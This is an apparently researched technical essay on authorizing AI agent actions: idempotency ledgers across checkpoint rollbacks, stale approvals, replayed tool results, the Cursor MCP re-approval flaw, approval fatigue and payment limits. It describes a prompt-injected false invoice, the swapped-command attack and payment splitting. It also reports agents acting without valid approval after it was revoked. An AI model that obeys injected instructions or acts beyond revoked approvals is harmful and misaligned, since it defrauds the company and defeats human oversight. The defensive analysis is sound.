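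Wu and colleagues also produced a double payment under one approval in LangGraph. A single node made the payment and then fetched the receipt, and LangGraph saved its state only after both steps. When fetching the receipt failed, the latest checkpoint still showed an approved, unpaid invoice. The only record that the agent had used the approval was in the unsaved state, and the repeated payment request had no fixed idempotency key.

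Saving an agent's state before it acts, instead of afterwards, doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and other outside changes, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery failed in 90 cases. When it saved the action as complete before acting, recovery failed in 93. An agent that acts first can repeat a payment after it is restored, while one that saves first can skip a payment that was never made. The failure rates are high because every crash came at the worst moment, but both orders have such a moment.

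The final output may not show that the agent repeated an action. In *Nexus* (2026), a test of four recovery methods, an agent crashed after an outside service had saved a change but before the agent had recorded it. All 24 runs of the six-step job eventually produced the correct output. The runs should have made 144 changes in total, but the service recorded 174.

### Keeping the record out of the rollback

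The ledger therefore needs an entry like CapLease's Prepared state, which the gateway saves with the idempotency key before it contacts the bank. The ledger must also be outside everything that operators or users can roll back. The invoice example then ends differently:

| Time | Event | What the agent's state shows | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager confirms | Approved, unpaid | Issued |
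| 10:01 | The operators save a checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | Issued |
| 10:02 | The gateway saves the key and then pays | Paid | Prepared, then Committed |
| 10:05 | The server fails | Lost | Committed |
| 10:06 | The operators restore the checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | Committed |
| 10:07 | The agent proposes the payment again and gets the original receipt | Paid | Committed |

The same rule applies to records of used nonces, spending totals and withdrawn permissions. These records can't safely return to an earlier version, although the agent's conversation, plans and drafts can.

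Saving the key only in the agent's checkpoints is not enough. The key would survive a restart from the latest checkpoint, but it would be lost if the agent were restored to a checkpoint made before the key existed. If the gateway runs on the same machine as the agent, restoring a whole-machine checkpoint will roll back the ledger too.

The gateway also has to wait for the storage to confirm that it has saved the key. LangGraph can be set to save progress only when a run ends or pauses, to save in the background while the next step runs, or to finish saving before the next step starts. A crash can lose the latest progress under the first two settings. By default, AWS's software likewise starts a step without waiting for confirmation that the start has been recorded.

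Some frameworks give each tool call an identifier, but it may be unreliable as an idempotency key. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that a framework may issue a new identifier when it runs the same step again. A key chosen by the developer, such as "refund" followed by the order number, stays the same when the step is repeated.

After a crash, the gateway has to decide what each ledger entry means. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, distinguishes three cases:

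- If there is no entry, the gateway never began the call.
- If there is an entry but the software can prove that it did not send the request, it can release the permission.
- If the request may have gone out, the permission stays reserved or used, and the outcome is unknown until the service provides evidence.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, has a similar rule against automatically returning used permissions. Such a rule prevents repeats but can leave work unresolved. When Xu kept the ledger but turned off the step that checks with the outside service, none of 100 crashes after an action led to a duplicate, but all 100 outcomes remained unknown. Xu's full system resolved such cases but ran at about one-seventh the speed of a version with no protection.

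### Returning the old result or starting a new branch

People often roll an agent back because they want it to do something different. The gateway must then distinguish a repeat of the old action from a deliberate new one.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number or time have changed, the agent gets the recorded result. If the payee or amount has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch, a separate line of work from the same checkpoint.

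They did not build or test this defence. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker. If it mistook a second genuine $500 invoice for a repeat, the supplier would go unpaid for that invoice. For payments, fixed rules that compare the payee, amount and invoice number are easier to check than a model's judgement.

Khan proves that if a retry and a request for a new branch look identical, no program can always handle both correctly. Suppose the manager's "yes" arrives twice for the same checkpoint. The second could be a network copy, which should have no effect, or a deliberate request to carry out the action again on a new branch. The request needs a marker, such as a branch number, to distinguish the two.

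After a restore, the program also has to act on the new answer to an approval question. Khan answered "yes" to an approval question in LangGraph, then returned to the checkpoint and answered "no", but the program used the "yes" both times.

A new branch should also need new approval. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats a restored agent as a new version that needs its own authorization, and does not restore spent budgets or used approvals. Similarly, in *Beyond Memory* (2026), restoring an agent's memory does not change its current permissions, policies or revocations. If the manager rewinds the agent to have it pay a different supplier, the agent can reuse its notes on the contract but not the earlier confirmation.

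A record of past calls can't replace this approval, because some harmful actions after a failure don't repeat earlier calls. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about a quarter of recoveries from partly completed work caused harm. A third of the harmful recoveries in their sample did not duplicate an earlier action. In some of these, the agent emptied a cart the user had filled earlier or ordered the wrong product. Most of this evidence comes from one simulated shopping app and from failed code rather than restored checkpoints.

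### When the ledger itself goes back

A ledger kept outside the agent's checkpoints can still lose records when it is restored from its own backup. If the company restores last night's copy, the ledger will be missing this morning's payments, and a used confirmation may look unused. Zheng and colleagues cite a user report of this kind about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and tokens. A single-use token reappeared after a restore, and the user could not revoke it.

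*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a system that can detect old copies of its data. The system ties a hash of its current data to a hardware counter that can only go up. Every change raises the counter, so an older copy no longer matches it. Administrators can still roll the data back on purpose, but the system logs the rollback as a new operation and raises the counter again.

The counter shows that entries are missing but cannot recover them. Zhu and Wang's guarantees do not cover this situation, because they depend on the ledger never returning to an earlier state.

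After restoring an old ledger, the gateway should stop all consequential actions and cancel every confirmation from before the restore. The company must then compare the ledger with the bank's records before the manager approves anything again, since the manager may not remember which invoices the agent has paid. Keys derived from invoice numbers help if the bank still has them on record, because the gateway can recalculate them.

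## How can a recent approval rest on out-of-date facts?

An approval can go out of date because the facts change after it is given, even without a crash, a rollback or a repeated request. Suppose the manager confirms the $500 payment at 10:00, and the confirmation is valid for 30 minutes. At 10:10 a colleague records that the supplier has moved to a new bank. At 10:20 the agent uses the confirmation. It is genuine, unexpired and unused, so the gateway accepts it and sends $500 to the old account.

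The confirmation is only 20 minutes old, but the manager relied on a fact that is no longer true. The supplier has stopped using the account shown on the screen.

Leaving the account number out of the confirmation would not help, because the gateway would then look up the account at 10:20 and pay one the manager had never seen. If a fraudster sent the request to change the bank details, paying the new account would be worse than paying the old one. The gateway should pay neither account until the manager has seen the change.

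### The gap between checking and acting

Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" flaw. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts as though it were still true. In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a file. Before the program opens the file by name, the user makes that name point to a different file.

An agent leaves a much longer gap between calls than an ordinary program does, because the model has to read the result of one call before it proposes the next. That usually takes seconds, and waiting for a person to confirm can take hours.

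An approval can go out of date because of a change unrelated to the payment's own details. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each request is within the limit when the software checks it, but if both go through, the team has spent 11. Peng calls this stale authorization, or stale approval if the gap between check and transfer comes from a person's review.

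Peng offers two remedies for slow reviews. The software can reserve the credit while the person decides, or it can check the budget again when the person answers. Reserving the credit stops others from spending it, while a second check may block a payment that the person has just approved.

### What tests of agents have found

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, August 2025) was the first study of this flaw in language-model agents. Little research has followed so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and the systems they run on, and put only two in this category.

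Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs. They judged by hand that 56 were vulnerable, because an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. They then tried three countermeasures with the model GPT-4o:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Tasks with vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
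| State monitoring | A model lists risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor stops the agent before it completes such a pair | It detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned |
| Tool fusing | The software runs a risky pair of calls as a single tool | The gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Over 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is weak evidence of an effect. The 12% is also far below the share of vulnerable plans, so the two figures probably measure different things.

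Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it prevents the model from reading the first result before the second call. It therefore suits decisions that ordinary code can make, such as whether two account numbers match. A change can still occur in the fraction of a second between the two calls unless the service carries them out as a single operation.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents failed tests of this kind. Three resisted changes to the page's layout because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, but this doesn't help when the price changes and the button stays the same.

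Jiang and colleagues then added software that watches the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. They tested it on one agent program, which had previously failed all 14 test cases. With the software in place, none of the cases failed in ten runs of each. A warning in the prompt made no difference.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, because browsers cannot check a page and click on it in one indivisible step. The software also raises needless alarms when a page refreshes its advertisements. It monitors only the page, so it would miss a change of bank details in a company database unless the page updated too.

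*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a narrower check for browsers. Just before a request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the ones the person approved. This check catches a web page that swaps the recipient after the person clicks. It would let the 10:20 payment through, because the account number in the request is the one the manager approved.

### A genuine result from the wrong task

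An agent can also rely on a fact that belongs to a different task. The software around a model keeps tool results in queues, caches and saved sessions, and may deliver one to the wrong task. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReplayBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do when this happens. In its example, one task checks order 1837. The software delivers the unaltered result to another task, which is supposed to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

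The main experiment covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, usually with ten runs of each combination. On average, 64.9% of runs ended with a wrong change to the simulated system. Model averages ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Framework averages varied far less, from 61% to 69%.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Zhi and colleagues print the instructions for one email test, in which the agent must verify an attachment and send it. The instructions allow the agent to act on any approved item already visible in the session if the check is still running. An agent that sent the wrong attachment was therefore partly following instructions.

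Old results about the right object caused even more errors. In a file-sharing test, the agent received a genuine approval for the correct file, but the circumstances behind the approval had since changed. Of 24 combinations of model and framework, 22 accepted the outdated approval in every run. Qwen3.8-Max always accepted it, although it had never shared the wrong file in the main experiment.

Labels marking a result as very old reduced GPT-5.5's errors from 100% to 60%, and a notice that the permission had been revoked reduced them to 20%. Each figure comes from ten runs.

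Zhi and colleagues therefore tested three defences at the gateway. The last column of the table applies each one to the invoice example.

| Defence | Rule | When it stopped the replay | Would it stop the 10:20 payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching results to calls | Deliver a result only to the call that is waiting for it | Before the agent saw the result | No, because the old account number came from the agent's own call |
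| One-shot tickets | Require an unused ticket from the same session for every action | When the agent tried to act | No, because nobody has used the ticket |
| World-state epochs | Give each object a number that rises when its state changes, and refuse results with an old number | When the agent tried to act | Yes, if new bank details raise the number |

All three reduced errors to zero in the tests and refused no legitimate actions. The tests used one model, one framework and two kinds of work.

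A simpler defence checks only that a result concerns the same object as the current task, such as invoice 1042. This blocked results about the wrong object but missed every duplicate, because a second copy of "invoice 1042 is approved" names the right invoice even after the agent has paid it. The defence also let through outdated and out-of-order results in all ten runs of each test, because an object's identity doesn't show what has already happened to it.

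### Approvals that stay valid after a change

Many agent programs let a person approve something once and never ask again, which is dangerous because what they approved may change later. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had this flaw in 2025. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first appeared, but not when it later changed.

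According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, an attacker could replace the command in an approved entry without triggering a new prompt. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's machine. The flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 and had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The record, last updated on 4 August 2025, lists no known exploitation.

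Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu discovered the flaw. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) traces it to the way Cursor stored approvals. Cursor linked each approval to the entry's name and ignored the command. In their demonstration, the researchers got approval for a harmless command, then replaced it with one that gave them control of the computer each time the user opened the project. They reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt.

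*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw. In five, including the Cursor case, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it. In the other 12, nothing the approval depended on had changed, but the program did something the approval had never covered.

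An "always allow" setting can be safer if the program records exactly what it covers. Santos-Grueiro accepts such settings if the recorded scope includes the operation's full input and the system derives a separate permission for each action. "Always allow payments to this supplier" would then have to specify the account and a maximum amount, and would not cover payments to a new account.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for reusing an earlier decision. The approval policy must be the same version, the current evidence and the evidence the first reviewer saw must match once both are put in a standard form, and the reviewer must still have the authority to approve. Each reuse creates a new record that points back to the original decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by replaying records of past decisions, not in a working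 approval system.

This design applies the policy in force when a transaction began. If the company tightens its rules at 10:10, a payment that began at 10:00 can still go through under the old ones. One of the OpenClaw advisories treats similar behaviour as a security flaw, so a company should decide in advance whether new rules apply to transactions already under way.

### Version numbers and named facts

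The gateway can detect the change of bank details if the supplier's record has a version number that rises with every edit. The confirmation includes the number from 10:00, say version 7. At 10:20 the gateway makes a conditional write that requires the same number:

```
UPDATE supplier
SET    paying_invoice = 1042
WHERE  id = 88 AND version = 7
```

The colleague's edit at 10:10 raised the version to 8, so the database changes nothing and the gateway asks the manager for approval again. If the write had succeeded, the gateway would have contacted the bank. The company's software must refuse edits to the bank details while `paying_invoice` is set. Otherwise, the account could still change before the payment leaves.

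Version numbers also stop the payment after harmless edits, such as a corrected phone number. The gateway can avoid this by checking the facts that matter:

```
WHERE  id = 88 AND account = '4471' AND status = 'active'
```

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on 16 operations in a real database, such as deleting files and granting access. They made harmless or harmful changes just before each write. They also tested five hazards that the list of named facts did not cover.

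| What the gateway checks | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions from listed hazards | Unlisted hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| The record's version number | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Named facts | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% doesn't predict how often a version check would interrupt real work. The experiment does show the trade-off. A version check can catch changes that nobody thought to list, while a check of named facts covers only the facts on its list. For payments, a company could give the bank details their own version number, so that a new phone number doesn't affect it.

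The gateway must keep its own record of the version number the model saw. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. When they used the number the software had recorded, none did. Some models often wrote the wrong number. If a model had seen version 7 but wrote 8, and a harmful edit had just raised the record to version 8, the check passed.

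The live approval must also be for the current version of the payment. Suppose one manager approves the payment at version 7, and another approves it at version 8 but then withdraws that approval. If a gateway checks separately that some approval is live and that some approval is for version 8, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers the new bank details. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval that meets every condition.

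A refusal should include the reason. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on cases where no retry was safe. When the models were told only that the version had changed and were given an out-of-date copy of the record, they retried in 48% of cases. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, the models retried in 1.6%.

### How long should an approval last?

An expiry time limits how long a premise has to change, so the right lifetime depends on how quickly the facts change. If a fact changes at random, on average once every M hours, the chance that it changes during a lifetime of L hours is

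**1 − e^(−L/M)**

The table gives this chance for three facts, with assumed rates of change:

| Fact | Average time between changes | 5-minute lifetime | 30-minute lifetime | 6-hour lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's bank details | 2 years | 0.0005% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| An invoice's status | 10 days | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| A ticket price | 1 hour | 8% | 39% | 99.8% |

For small risks, the longest acceptable lifetime is roughly M multiplied by the acceptable chance that an approval is outdated. A company that tolerates one outdated approval in a thousand could let an approval last about 17 hours if it depends only on bank details, 14 minutes if it depends on the invoice's status, and under four seconds if it depends on the ticket price. A person can't approve a purchase that quickly, so the manager should approve a maximum price and let the gateway check the ticket price against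 it at the moment of purchase.

The formula assumes that changes to the facts are unrelated to the approval. An attacker who can change the facts will wait until the approval exists, as in the Cursor attack, so a short approval lifetime can't replace checking the facts.

An approval can also end when the work it was for is finished. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent temporary permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them as soon as that part is done.

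### When a withdrawal and a payment cross

Suppose the manager cancels at 10:20, just as the gateway is about to pay. If one ledger holds the approval, it can easily determine whether the cancellation or the gateway's claim arrived first. If the claim came first, the ledger should notify the manager that the cancellation was too late, so that nobody assumes the payment was stopped.

The order is harder to control when one service holds the approval and another carries out the action. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the software checked the permission in a separate service and then wrote to the database. When they revoked the permission between these steps, the write still went through, producing unsafe actions in 9.1% of all trials. One test condition in eleven would make up 9.1% of trials, so the revocation probably came too late every time. When they timed the revocation randomly,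 the rate was at most 0.5%.

Santos-Grueiro proposes connecting the two services with a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for the exact action and that expires after a time τ. The service that acts uses up this permission in the same atomic step as the action. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the action happens no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, a cancellation could arrive up to 32 seconds before the payment and still fail to stop it. To make cancellations take effect at once, the services would have to either let the manager revoke reservations or coordinate every payment directly.

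Checking only a record's version does not catch a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing the approval doesn't change the record. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed software bugs and released the fixes. For three of the models, all 12 releases went out after someone had silently revoked the approval, because the release service checked only the state of the code. When the service also checked the approval, none went out.

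Agents can help if the system tells them about the change. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals or changed the facts behind them while five models worked on office tasks. The instructions stated that approval had to remain valid. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an unauthorized action when it received no notice of the change, and one when it did. A small Qwen model's count fell only from 26 to 15, mostly because it had sent the write before the notice could arrive. In some runs without a notice, the agent had no way to discover the change.

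### Facts that have no version number

Two of the five unlisted hazards passed every check in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. In one, a job started using a file that the agent was about to delete. The job's reference to the file was in a different table, so the file's version stayed the same.

Making the delete command search for references to the file solved only part of the problem. The search found references that were already saved, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was still saving. It worked reliably only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so that the second program had to wait and then read the first program's changes. This added about 0.2 milliseconds to each deletion.

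Other facts need different treatment:

| Fact | Why a version number can miss the change | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The team's remaining budget | It depends on many separate payments | Keep the total in one record that every payment must update |
| The contract ends at noon | Nobody edits the record when noon arrives | Compare the end time with a trusted clock before paying |
| The supplier has closed its account | The company's record stays the same until someone updates it | Contact the supplier through details already on file |
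| The price on another company's website | The site may not accept an order with a condition attached | Include a maximum price if the site allows it, or check just before buying |
| The manager has changed their mind | Nobody may have recorded it | Make cancelling easy, and ask again if the delay is long |

Some systems also check after the agent acts. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the changes an agent made with the approved ones before it allows further work. It detected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault tested. If the changes are in the company's own database, the software can discard them before they become permanent, but if the bank has already sent $500 to the wrong account, the check can only stop the agent from telling the manager that the supplier has been paid.

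## What can fresh authorization not prove, and how often should a person be asked?

An approval can be wrong from the start, even if no facts change afterward. Suppose a fraudster emails the company's agent a false invoice for $500 with a real supplier's name, the fraudster's account number, and an instruction in small print to list it with the day's routine payments. The instruction is a prompt injection, and the agent follows it.

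The agent proposes the payment and the gateway issues a new nonce. The manager sees a familiar name on the phone and confirms within a minute. The signature is valid, the timestamp is current and the nonce is unused, so the gateway pays the fraudster. The table applies the verifier's five questions to this payment.

| Question | What the gateway can establish | What remains open | Other defence needed |
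|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | The company's agent proposed it and the manager's phone signed it | Who wrote the text that led the agent to propose it | Track where each argument came from, and reject account numbers taken from emails |
| Did someone permit exactly this action? | The manager signed this payee, account and amount | Whether the manager understood the request | A screen that compares the request with the company's records |
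| Is the message recent? | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Has anyone already used the permission? | No | Nothing | None |
| Is the action still wanted? | Nobody has cancelled it | Whether the company ever owed the money | Match the invoice to a purchase order, and call the supplier on a known number about new bank details |

Some current models resist most attacks of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July. The testers tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or leaked data. With an automated check reviewing the agent's actions, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03%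 without one. OpenAI has since updated its check.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the attempts were repeats of the same 72 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work. A fraudster can also keep sending new emails until one succeeds.

### Permission for one request, execution of another

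Software can also carry out something other than the request it checked. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, examine this problem for zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets an agent show that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private details that make it eligible. In their design, a gateway accepts a request if

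**VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) = 1 and Fresh(n, t, N) = 1**

Here π is the proof and pp is the public settings of the proof system. The statement x contains the agent's identity, hashes of the request and its circumstances, the policy version, a nonce n and a time t. Fresh is the usual check of the nonce and the time, where N is the gateway's list of used nonces. The proof has to cover the nonce, or an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

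Passing both tests does not guarantee that

**q_exec = q_auth**

where q_auth is the request in the proof and q_exec is the one the software carries out. The agent finishes the proof before the payment software runs. If a bug in that software then changes $500 to $5,000, the proof for $500 is still valid.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also point out that a proof can be valid under a badly written policy, such as one that fails to exclude new payees. They add that a proof does not show why the agent made the request, so an agent that has obeyed a fraudster's email can still produce a valid one.

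Showing that the action carried out was the one permitted requires evidence from the software that carries it out. The paper suggests remote attestation (hardware evidence of which program is running), a protected area of the processor, or signed receipts for completed actions. A receipt from the bank would let the gateway compare the payee and amount with its ledger, but only after the money has been sent. Attestation can show that the expected program is running, but that program may contain a bug. The paper's prototype took about a third of a second to check a proof and provided no evidence of execution.

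### What the person sees

A manager's signature is weak evidence of consent if the screen describes the action badly. The dynamic linking rule requires banks to protect the displayed payment details from tampering, but a display can be misleading even if nobody has altered it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that some products ask the user to allow an action without giving any context. Of the 290 user reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved uninformative prompts. One example is `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. A signature over that command would cover the script's name but not its contents, so the gateway would also have to include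 a hash of the script.

For payments, the trusted screen should take its description from the proposed action and the company's records, and leave out the agent's own summary. For the false invoice, it could show this:

- Pay $500 to the account ending 9920.
- The company has never paid this account.
- The supplier's account on file ends 4471.
- No purchase order matches this invoice.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend that tools show more clearly what an action will do and whether the user can undo it, and that they separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. This distinction matters for the false payment, where the agent may be allowed to pay invoices even though nobody wanted this one paid. The recommendations are based on practitioners'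 answers, and the study did not test new prompts.

### Approval as a habit

Even a clear prompt does little if the person no longer reads it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands.

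In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both the check and a person's approval would have raised that share to 89.6%.

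These figures may underestimate how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating a feature of its own product. The experiment covered computer commands, whereas a manager approving a payment may know that a supplier hasn't changed banks, which an automated check may have no way to learn.

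According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. People can still supervise an agent that prompts them less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

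### Do fewer prompts protect better?

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, a few well-described ones might protect them better. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives the user more to judge, although many rejections may be requests for a better plan, unrelated to safety.

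There are several ways to ask less often, each with its own weakness:

| Method | How it reduces prompts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works freely in an isolated area | Someone has to configure access for each new capability |
| Plan approval | The person approves the whole plan at once | The agent may meet something the plan did not foresee |
| Automated check | A model lets safe actions through and stops risky ones | It misses some dangerous actions |
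| Standing rules | The person decides in advance which actions to allow | A rule may not suit a later case |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether asking less often helps. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions.

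| | Approve every action | A model screens actions first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model removed prompts only for requested actions and sent all seven unrequested ones to the participants. Participants had fewer prompts to read but did not block more of the unrequested actions. The group with rules did worst, mainly because its members put off the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had approved 133.

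This is evidence that cutting the number of prompts is not enough, but it has limits. Eighteen prompts in a short session are too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved.

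Asking less often would probably help only modestly, judging by Anthropic's figures. If the manager caught false invoices at the same rates as the testers caught dangerous commands, the average loss on a false $500 invoice would be $475 after many prompts (a 5% catch rate) and $415 after few (17%). Asking less often would save an average of $60 per false invoice, but the company would still lose most of the money. The screen also has to show something that lets the manager recognise the fraud, such as the unfamiliar account number.

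### How European payment law limits unapproved payments

European payment law already lets customers make some payments without approving each one. The European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication permits several exemptions, though banks do not have to use them:

| Type of payment | Limit on each payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value remote payment | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
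| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Payment to a payee on the customer's trusted list | None | None |
| Later payments in a series | Same amount and same payee | None |

For the last two types, the bank authenticates the customer when they set up the list or the series. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) set the UK limits for the low-value rule at £25 per payment and £85 in total, or five payments.

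The total limits allow slightly more spending than they appear to. Read literally, the €100 limit applies to previous payments, so a customer who has already spent exactly €100 could make one more exempt payment of €30. The total also depends on whether the limit covers a whole account or each authorised person separately, a question a bank asks in the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*. If a company gave three agents separate limits of $100, they could spend $300 between them.

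Under the trusted-payee exemption, an agent that lost track of a $500 payment to a trusted supplier could send it again without triggering authentication, although the bank would still monitor for fraud.

A customer can also agree in advance to payments that the merchant starts. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would exempt these payments from authentication if the customer takes no part in starting them. The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires authentication when the customer sets up such an arrangement remotely with the payment provider's involvement.

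The text has a similar rule for recurring bank transfers. The payer and payee must agree on the frequency and amount of payments, including when the amount may vary. The payer authenticates that agreement once. After that, the payee requests each transfer and the payer's bank sends it.

Suppose the manager authorizes one payment a month to the supplier, normally $500 but up to $600 for a larger delivery. The supplier then requests each payment without the agent's involvement. If the agent starts the payment itself, this exemption does not apply. Ashurst explains that current EU and UK rules require authentication when an agent starts a payment for a payer or sets up a mandate for payments that a merchant will start.

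The European Banking Authority will write the new regulation's detailed exemptions. It may base them on fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. Banks will still be able to require authentication for an exempt payment if they consider it risky.

### An agent that makes 200 calls a day

The same kinds of limit can work in a company's gateway. Suppose an agent makes up to 200 tool calls a day. On an ordinary day, 170 are harmless lookups, 25 are purchases of $12 each, and five are supplier invoices of $500 each. The table compares three policies. Its last column assumes an attacker controls the agent and turns all 200 calls into payments.

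| The manager has to confirm | Prompts on an ordinary day | Maximum daily loss without a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 30 | $0 |
| Payments above $30 | 5 | $6,000 |
| Payments above $30, and any that would take the day's unconfirmed total above $400 | 5 | $400 |

Asking about the lookups too would raise the first policy's prompts to 200 without reducing the loss from payments.

If the $30 limit is the only check, an attacker can avoid it by splitting a payment. To take $500, the attacker can have the agent make 16 payments of $30 and one of $20, and the manager will not see a prompt. Over 200 calls, the attacker can take $6,000. With the daily total, the gateway asks the manager when unconfirmed payments reach $400. If the agent has already made its $300 of ordinary purchases, the attacker can take only $100 before that prompt.

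The daily total should not reset when the manager confirms something, unlike the European limits, which do reset. If a $100 limit reset after each confirmation, the five invoice confirmations would divide the day into six periods. An attacker could take $100 in each, or $600 in all, by waiting for the manager to approve each genuine invoice.

The zero in the first row holds only if the manager never confirms a bad payment. One mistaken confirmation can cost the full amount on the screen, whichever policy the company uses. A separate rule helps limit that loss, such as requiring a second person to approve payments above $2,000.

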